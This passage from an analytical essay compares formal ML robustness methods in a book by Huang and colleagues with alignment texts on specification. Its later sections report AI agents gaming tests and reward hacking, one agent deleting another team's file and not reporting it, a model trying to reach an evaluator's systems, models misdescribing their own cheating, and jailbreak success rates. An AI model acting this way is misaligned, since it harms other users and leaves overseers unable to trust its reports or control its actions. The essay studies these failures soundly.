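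Conformal prediction returns a set of labels instead of one. To get 90% coverage, the hospital could take 99 labelled X-rays that the model didn't train on and score each as one minus the probability the model gave the correct label. The 90th smallest score becomes the threshold. For a new X-ray, the method scores every possible label the same way and returns those at or below the threshold. The set contains the correct label at least 90% of the time, provided the new X-ray comes from the same source as the 99.

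Huang's page describes both methods as giving "per-input certificates", which overstates what basic conformal prediction guarantees. Each input gets its own prediction set, but the 90% coverage is an average across patients. Coverage could be 94% for the most common nine tenths of patients and only 54% for the rest. An attacker who alters X-rays also breaks the assumption that old and new X-rays come from the same source.

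Probabilistic robustness measures the proportion of perturbations that change the label, rather than whether any does. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, prefer this measure because every practical application tolerates some risk and it is rarely possible to prove that no perturbation causes an error. If 3,000 random perturbations cause no error, an engineer can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in a thousand would.

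This answers the scaling objection if the danger is sensor noise or wear, as it mostly is for an underwater vehicle, but not if someone is attacking the model, because an attacker doesn't choose perturbations at random. Of the three methods, only randomised smoothing covers every perturbation up to a given size.

### Training for robustness

Adversarial training tries to make the model itself more robust. It looks for the weights $\theta$ that give the lowest loss $J$ under the worst perturbation:

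$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|r\| \le \epsilon} J(\theta, x + r, y)\Big]$$

Training alternates between the two parts. With the weights fixed, projected gradient descent searches for the perturbation of each training image that raises the loss most. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed images. With ten attack steps per image, training takes roughly eleven times as much computation. The attack may miss the worst perturbation, so the method doesn't prove that the finished model is robust.

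Adversarial training often reduces ordinary accuracy as well. Suppose each input has two features. Feature A is 1 or −1 and matches the label 90% of the time, and feature B is 0.01 or −0.01 and always matches it. Ordinary training can reach 100% accuracy by using B. But an attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.02 can erase or reverse B, so no model can be more than 90% accurate under attack. Adversarial training leads the model to rely on A, which lowers its ordinary accuracy from 100% to 90%.

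In experiments by Dong and colleagues, adversarial training raised the test error on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, from 8.5% to 16.3%. On handwritten digits the error fell slightly, from 2.4% to 2.1%, so the effect on test error depends on the task.

Ladner and colleagues give current figures for six image classifiers trained with both adversarial examples and interval bounds. Certified accuracy is the share of 10,000 test images that the model labels correctly and for which α,β-CROWN proves the model robust within 1,000 seconds. The limit is the largest change allowed to any one value in an image, on a scale where 1 is the full brightness range.

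| Images and limit | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Unsettled in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

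A model built to withstand changes of eight brightness steps is about 26 points less accurate on ordinary images than one built for two steps. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, because some images the verifier leaves undecided may also be robust. At a limit of two steps (2/255), the wide network's robust accuracy could be anywhere from 60.28% to 74.61%, and the standard network's from 66.04% to 72.62%. The wide network may therefore be more robust than the standard one but harder to verify.

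Huang, Jin and their colleagues have used PAC-Bayes theory to improve training. One common form of the bound holds with probability at least $1 - \delta$ for $n$ independent training examples:

$$\text{error on new data} \le \text{error on training data} + \sqrt{\frac{KL(Q\|P) + \ln(2\sqrt{n}/\delta)}{2n}}$$

$P$ is a probability distribution over weights that the researcher chooses before seeing the data, and $Q$ is the distribution after training. Both errors are averages over $Q$. The KL term measures how far $Q$ is from $P$. With 50,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, a KL of 500 adds 7 percentage points to the training error, and a KL of 5,000 adds 22.

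Researchers can try to reduce the bound during training. Jin's 2022 paper derived a version of the bound for adversarial training and tightened it by adjusting the variances and correlations of the weights. Huang reports that this measurably improved several existing forms of adversarial training. The bounds are less useful as guarantees because they are still loose for large models, according to his page.

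### Reliability in use

Reliability depends on what the system meets as well as on the model. If $Op_i$ is the share of inputs of kind $i$ in the operational profile and $\lambda_i$ is the failure rate on that kind, the overall failure rate is

$$\lambda = \sum_i Op_i\,\lambda_i$$

Suppose an underwater vehicle takes 70% of its pictures in clear water, 25% in murky water and 5% in near darkness, and its classifier fails on 0.01%, 0.1% and 2% of them respectively. The overall failure rate is 0.007% + 0.025% + 0.1% = 0.132%, and the dark pictures cause three quarters of the failures. At a site where 65% of the pictures are clear, 25% murky and 10% dark, the same classifier would fail on about 0.23% of them. Even at the original rate of 0.132%, the chance of getting through 1,000 independent pictures without a failure is only 27%.

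To estimate this rate, Dong and colleagues divide the input space into cells small enough that all inputs in a cell should have the same correct label. They then estimate from data how often inputs fall in each cell, sample each cell to find its failure rate, and add up the failure rates, weighted by those frequencies. In a demonstration with two-dimensional inputs and 62,500 cells, the plain average of the cells' failure rates was 0.0030, but the weighted rate was 0.0049, because inputs were most common near the boundary between the labels. The paper also gives an upper confidence bound of 0.004899, which fits its formula only if the column of "variances" contains standard deviations. If the column does contain variances, the bound should be about 0.0088.

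Images have too many dimensions for such a grid. For the underwater vehicle, the researchers compressed each image to eight numbers, estimated the operational profile in that smaller space and tested a random sample of small regions around real images. The vehicle, a simulated BlueROV2, had to follow a route, recognise six kinds of object, such as pipes and oil barrels, and dock. Adversarial training lowered the estimated failure rate of its object detector.

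The ground vehicle was a physical Jackal robot that had to recognise five traffic signs. Adversarial training reduced its detector's mean average precision, a standard measure of detection accuracy, from 0.98 to about 0.81. Dong and colleagues warn that such a large loss can make a model less reliable overall, even if it resists perturbations better.

The estimates depend on seven assumptions, and two of them are especially doubtful. The first is that the data represent actual use, although developers often collect equal numbers of each kind of object. The second is that the model's majority answer is correct in any cell without labelled data. If the model mislabels an entire cell of this kind, the method records a failure rate of zero instead of one. Dong and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest paying people to label more inputs.

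### From a failure rate to a safety argument

A misclassified picture causes harm only if the vehicle acts on it. To trace how such an error could lead to an accident, Dong and colleagues start with HAZOP, a hazard analysis in which experts go through the system and ask what would happen if, for example, a signal were late, wrong or missing. A wrong value from the object detector can lead to erratic navigation and a collision with the pipe the vehicle came to inspect. The team then draws a fault tree, a diagram that shows which combinations of component failures lead to the accident.

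The tree turns a target for the whole system into one for the classifier. Suppose a collision requires both a misclassification and the failure of a backup sonar, which fails one time in 100. If the two fail independently and the target is one collision per 100,000 pictures, the classifier may misclassify at most one picture in 1,000. The rate of 0.00132 from the earlier example is too high, so the developers would have to retrain the model or improve the sonar. If the same conditions cause both to fail, the real risk is higher than calculated.

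The results go into a safety case, a structured argument that supports the claim "the system is acceptably safe" with narrower claims and finally with evidence. British regulation requires safety cases for nuclear energy. The safety case for the underwater vehicle is incomplete, because it covers how the model classifies objects but not how it locates or tracks them, or whether it detects them in time. It also lacks a firm safety target for the whole system. Dong and colleagues suggest that the vehicle should be at least as safe as human divers or remote operators doing the same work, but statistics on human performance are scarce.

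## How this view of safety compares with that of alignment texts

The safety case for the underwater vehicle starts from accidents that engineers can name in advance, such as hitting a pipe. Alignment texts, by contrast, are mostly about how to make an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend when nobody can spell that out in full.

One of these texts, the course *Introduction to ML Safety* ("ML" stands for machine learning), has nearly the same name as the book, and a student could easily mistake its subject for the book's. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit concerned mainly with catastrophic risks from AI, launched the course in August 2022. Dan Hendrycks, who developed it, selected topics for their bearing on existential risk, or "x-risk", the danger of a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers. According to *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety Course*,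 it covers areas that "many reasonable people concerned about AI x-risk think are valuable".

### Topics and failures

The course starts with an introduction to safety engineering, followed by a section on robustness to adversarial attacks and rare events. The next section, on monitoring, covers anomaly detection, uncertainty, tools for looking inside a model, and trojans (also called backdoors). A section called "control" in the syllabus and "alignment" in the announcement covers honesty, ethics and how a model could learn human values. The section on "systemic safety" covers using machine learning for forecasting, cyberdefence and cooperation.

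*Machine Learning Safety* and the ML Safety course both teach how to attack an image classifier and why backdoors are dangerous, but for partly different reasons. Huang, Jin and Ruan describe a backdoor as something an attacker plants. Thomas Woodside, who helped create the course, also compares backdoors to a "treacherous turn", in which a model behaves well until it has a chance to do harm. He made the comparison in a reply to a student's review, *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course*.

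Hendrycks's textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, differs more from *Machine Learning Safety*. It has 166 pages on safety and 214 on ethics and society. Its longest chapter, at 84 pages, is about collective action problems, while the chapter on the safety of a single agent has 61. Hendrycks counts malicious use, accidents, competition that erodes safety standards, and loss of control over autonomous systems as ways a society can fail. Suppose a terrorist asks a chatbot how to make a nerve agent and gets a correct answer. This is a central case for Hendrycks, but none of Huang's eight properties has failed, because nobody altered an input, poisoned the data or stole the model.

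CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, divides AI safety into robustness, assurance and specification. Most of *Machine Learning Safety* belongs under robustness, which means that a system stays within safe limits even in unfamiliar settings. Assurance means making a system easy for human operators to analyse and understand, which the proofs covered in one of the book's chapters don't necessarily do. A doctor could have a proof that no small change to an X-ray alters the diagnosis and still not know why the model made it. The book contributes least to specification, which means ensuring that a system behaves as its designer intended.

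The course's sections on robustness, monitoring and control match CSET's three categories closely. Its section on systemic safety falls outside them, as does most of Hendrycks's textbook, because CSET restricts the term "AI safety" to technical solutions. The Liverpool book covers model stealing and membership inference, which don't fit the three categories well either.

The student who reviewed the course, an engineer from the oil and gas industry, liked its use of established safety engineering but found the line between robustness and alignment blurred. The student asks why a model wouldn't be aligned if its goals carry over reliably from training to use. Two examples in the review help to answer this, because better robustness might have helped in the second but not the first. In a boat-racing game, an agent exploited a bug to collect points instead of playing the game well, so the reward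 itself was wrong. In a maze game, a simulated mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner during training. When the researchers moved the cheese, the mouse still ran to the corner. The reward for reaching the cheese was fine, but the mouse had learned a different goal that earned the same reward during training.

The student also complains that the course lacks concrete accounts of how today's systems could lead to catastrophe. He or she doubts that methods for image classifiers, such as training on rotated pictures, will help align much more powerful systems. Woodside agrees about the rotated pictures, but thinks such methods can still give insight into what general robustness requires. The doubt applies even more to the Liverpool book, which relies more on image classifiers.

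### The chapter on reinforcement learning

Chapter 13 of the Liverpool book comes closest to the alignment texts, because its models choose actions instead of labels. Its bibliography includes *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early and influential paper on accidents in machine learning by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues. The lecture slides *AI Safety* list the paper's five problems: safe exploration, robustness to distributional shift (a change in the kind of input a system receives), negative side effects, reward hacking and scalable oversight. Chapter 13 covers distributional shift in its discussion of the move from simulation to real robots, but has no section on reward hacking.

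The chapter uses verifiers made for image networks to check three properties of a robot's policy: policy generalisation, state-based robustness and temporal robustness. Policy generalisation concerns situations that the robot didn't meet in training. Checking it could expose the mouse's mistake, but only if someone thought to test the mouse with the cheese moved.

State-based robustness concerns one moment at a time. Suppose a robot measures its distance from the wall ahead, with an error of up to 10 centimetres. Each second it moves forward by half the distance beyond 1 metre, or backs away if it is closer than that. At 3 metres from the wall it should move 1 metre, and with sensor error it moves between 0.95 and 1.05 metres. A verifier can prove this in much the same way as it proves that small changes to a photograph don't change the label a classifier gives it.

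Temporal robustness concerns the whole journey, over which errors can build up. After one second the robot is between 1.95 and 2.05 metres from the wall, a range of 10 centimetres. The robot moves further when it is further from the wall, which corrects earlier errors. The true range never exceeds 20 centimetres, and the robot stays at least 90 centimetres from the wall. But if the verifier treats the robot's position and its next movement as unrelated, the calculated range grows to 25 centimetres after two seconds, and after six the verifier can no longer rule out a collision.

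*Reachability Verification Based Reliability Assessment for Deep Reinforcement Learning Controlled Robotics* (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) uses Taylor models to reduce this problem. A Taylor model combines a polynomial, which describes how later values depend on the starting state, with an interval for the remaining error. This produces a strip that contains every path the robot might take. The policy passes if the strip doesn't touch any area that engineers have marked as unsafe. The researchers then weight the starting states by how often they occur, as in the reliability estimates for classifiers, to get the probability of a crash from a random start.

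Robots usually learn in simulators because real crashes are expensive, but a real robot's sensors are less exact than simulated ones. In *Dependability Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning based Robotics and Autonomous Systems*, which chapter 13 cites, Dong, Zhao and Huang (2021) added increasing amounts of noise to a robot's sensors and found that it became less safe and less robust. An engineer who knows how noisy the real site is can use such results to judge whether the robot will be safe enough there. Such tests cover only the differences that the engineer thought to simulate, and *EnnCore* (Dong, Zhao and Huang, 2022) still lists unknown environments as a challenge.

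### A robot with the wrong reward

Suppose a delivery robot earns 20 points for delivering a parcel, which ends the run, and loses many points for crashing. To stop it from standing still, the designer adds 1 point for every step on which it moves. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a well-trained robot will then drive in circles forever, because that is worth 100 points, while a delivery after ten steps is worth about 28 in total.

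This robot could pass every check in the last few paragraphs. It circles just as well in rooms it has never seen, small sensor errors barely change its path, and it stays away from obstacles. The physical robot circles like the simulated one. This robot may also be easier to verify than one that does its job, since it never has to pass through a narrow doorway.

Dong, Zhao and Huang recognised this problem in their 2021 paper. They call a policy of going in circles "safe but unacceptable", so they propose a broader set of properties. They sort each moment of a run by risk, where the lowest level is being more than 3 metres from any obstacle and the highest is a crash, and count how often the robot moves between levels in 300 runs. A program called PRISM then uses these counts to compute the probability of various outcomes.

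Even so, their formula for safety counts any run that ends without a crash as a completed mission. A robot that circles in open space until its time runs out would get a perfect score of 1 for both safety and resilience, which measures how little a robot strays from a low-risk route. Its robustness score would be zero divided by zero, because the formula measures recovery from critical situations and the robot never gets into one. An engineer might notice that, but a robot that occasionally passed close to a wall and recovered would score 1 for robustness too.

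A much simpler measure, how often the robot reaches its goal, would show that it is failing at its task. Dong, Zhao and Huang also recorded this. Early in training, their robot avoided crashes without reaching the goal, so its safety score was high and its success rate was low. The comparison works because an engineer can easily define reaching a goal area.

### The specification argument

Many tasks are not like that. "Help this customer" and "tidy up this software project" have no goal area, and the case for thinking that the book's methods are not enough for them runs as follows:

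1. To certify a system, these methods need a written property to check it against.
2. For an open-ended task, nobody can write a property that captures everything the designer intended.
3. A system can therefore satisfy every written property and still do something the designer didn't intend.
4. So the methods can't, by themselves, certify that the system does what its designer intended.

The first premise is true of proofs, but less clearly true of statistical estimates. An engineer could run an agent on 3,000 tasks and pay people to judge the results, and these judges might recognise a failure even if they couldn't have defined it beforehand. This replaces the written property with human judgement, so the estimate depends on how accurate the judges are, and they may miss a failure if the agent's result looks right.

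Huang accepts something close to the second premise. In his slides he writes that it "can be impossible" for human experts to write a complete specification. He points to uncertain environments and to models that keep changing as they learn, whereas the course emphasises the usual reason in alignment research, that human values are hard to specify. Either reason is enough for the argument.

The robot experiments also show how hard it is to define even a narrow property. The resilience score improved as sensor noise increased. Dong, Zhao and Huang suggest that this may be partly because the worst routes ended in crashes, and their definition excludes crashed runs. A developer who compared robots by resilience alone might therefore choose one that crashes more often.

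### Agents that cheat

Tests of AI agents illustrate the third premise. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines reward hacking as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. In December 2026 the safety company Gray Swan published rates of such cheating in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. On average across 25 scenarios of ordinary tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%.

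*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports the highest cheating rate, 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash. It also describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. It did free up space, and nobody had altered its input. A proof that its behaviour stays the same under small changes to the input would only have shown that it deletes the file reliably.

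Cheating can also start without an example to copy. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, told agents that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. In the first round, with no earlier submissions to look at, 33% cheated. The rate was 94% among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted. A certificate for one agent working alone could therefore be poor evidence of how it behaves in a team.

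The course prepares a reader for this better than the Liverpool book. Its section on monitoring covers "proxy gaming", in which a model scores well on a stand-in for the real goal, and a method for detecting it by comparing the model's behaviour with that of a trusted model. The student reviewer objects that such a detector only measures how badly someone specified the goal. Woodside replies that the true goal may be hard to check, for example if it requires asking a large group of people, so an easier way to detect that a model has drifted from it would help a lot. Hendrycks's textbook covers the wider setting, including the pressure on companies to release such agents anyway.

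Machine Learning Safety is more useful for interpreting the numbers. An average of 0.8% over 25 scenarios could mean that a model cheats in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the others. Someone whose work resembles that scenario would see the model cheat far more often than 0.8% of the time. The book's readers know to ask for the operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input occurs in actual use, before treating a test result as a failure rate.

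### Replies to the argument

Partial properties can still prevent serious accidents. An agent that can't delete other teams' files won't do so even if its goals are wrong, and ordinary access permissions could enforce that rule without any proof about the model. For the underwater vehicle, "never hit the pipe" covers much of what its owners care about. The argument against relying on partial properties is strongest for general-purpose agents, where a list of forbidden actions is least likely to be complete.

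Attacks also remain a problem for language models and their safeguards. In a public Gray Swan contest in November 2026, 4,508 people tried 5.7 million times to get models to break their rules, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. On the company's benchmark for chemical weapons, an attack on GPT-6.2 Astra has a 1.4% chance of success on one attempt. If attempts were independent, an attacker with 50 tries would succeed about half the time. An aligned model that breaks its rules on the fiftieth try is still dangerous, so the book's focus on worst-case inputs is relevant to chatbots too, even if its proofs don't scale to them.

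Alignment research offers few guarantees. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it tested tried to cheat in some of its cybersecurity evaluations. In one case, a model facing a task that was impossible by mistake ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's systems. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* concludes that training this behaviour away "may not be easy". Formal methods have a similar limitation. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), which Huang co-wrote, observes that existing work on safety-critical systems with learned components "cannot actually achieve provable guarantees".

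These replies don't refute the argument, which is only that the book's methods can't certify intended behaviour by themselves. The methods can still be useful for agents, because a developer who fixes the reward also has to worry about attackers. But even if the developer stops every attack, the agent may delete other people's files.

### Huang's work on language models and agents

Huang's group has since moved closer to the subjects of the alignment texts. In 2024 it published a paper on guardrails, programs that check a language model's inputs and outputs while it is in use. Huang's reasons for them, given in his slides, are that language models are hard to analyse from the inside and need protection at run time. He also wants people from several disciplines to decide which properties a guardrail should enforce.

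He coordinates RobustifAI, a European project that runs from 2025 to 2028, with 18 partners in 11 countries and a budget of €9.3 million. It combines neural networks with logic and formal verification to make generative AI more robust. The planned uses are autonomous driving, robots that help care for patients, and cybersecurity.

Another project, funded by the AISI-led Alignment Project, is even closer to alignment. Huang's group is developing ways to estimate how often jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) work on AI agents, and how often the agents deceive people. Such failures may be too rare to measure by ordinary sampling. To be 95% confident that an agent deceives its user in fewer than one task in a million, an engineer would need to test it on about three million tasks and find no deception.

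Multilevel splitting, a standard method for estimating the probability of rare events, divides the path to failure into stages. If one run in ten reaches the first stage, one in ten of those reaches the second, and so on through six stages, the overall failure rate is one in a million. An engineer can estimate the rate at each stage from perhaps a thousand runs by restarting from the runs that got furthest.

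This makes rare failures much easier to measure, but someone still has to decide what counts as deception and how close a run has come to it. Asking the agent isn't a reliable way to find out. When AISI questioned models about their own attempts to cheat, the models' answers described those attempts as wrong less than half the time.
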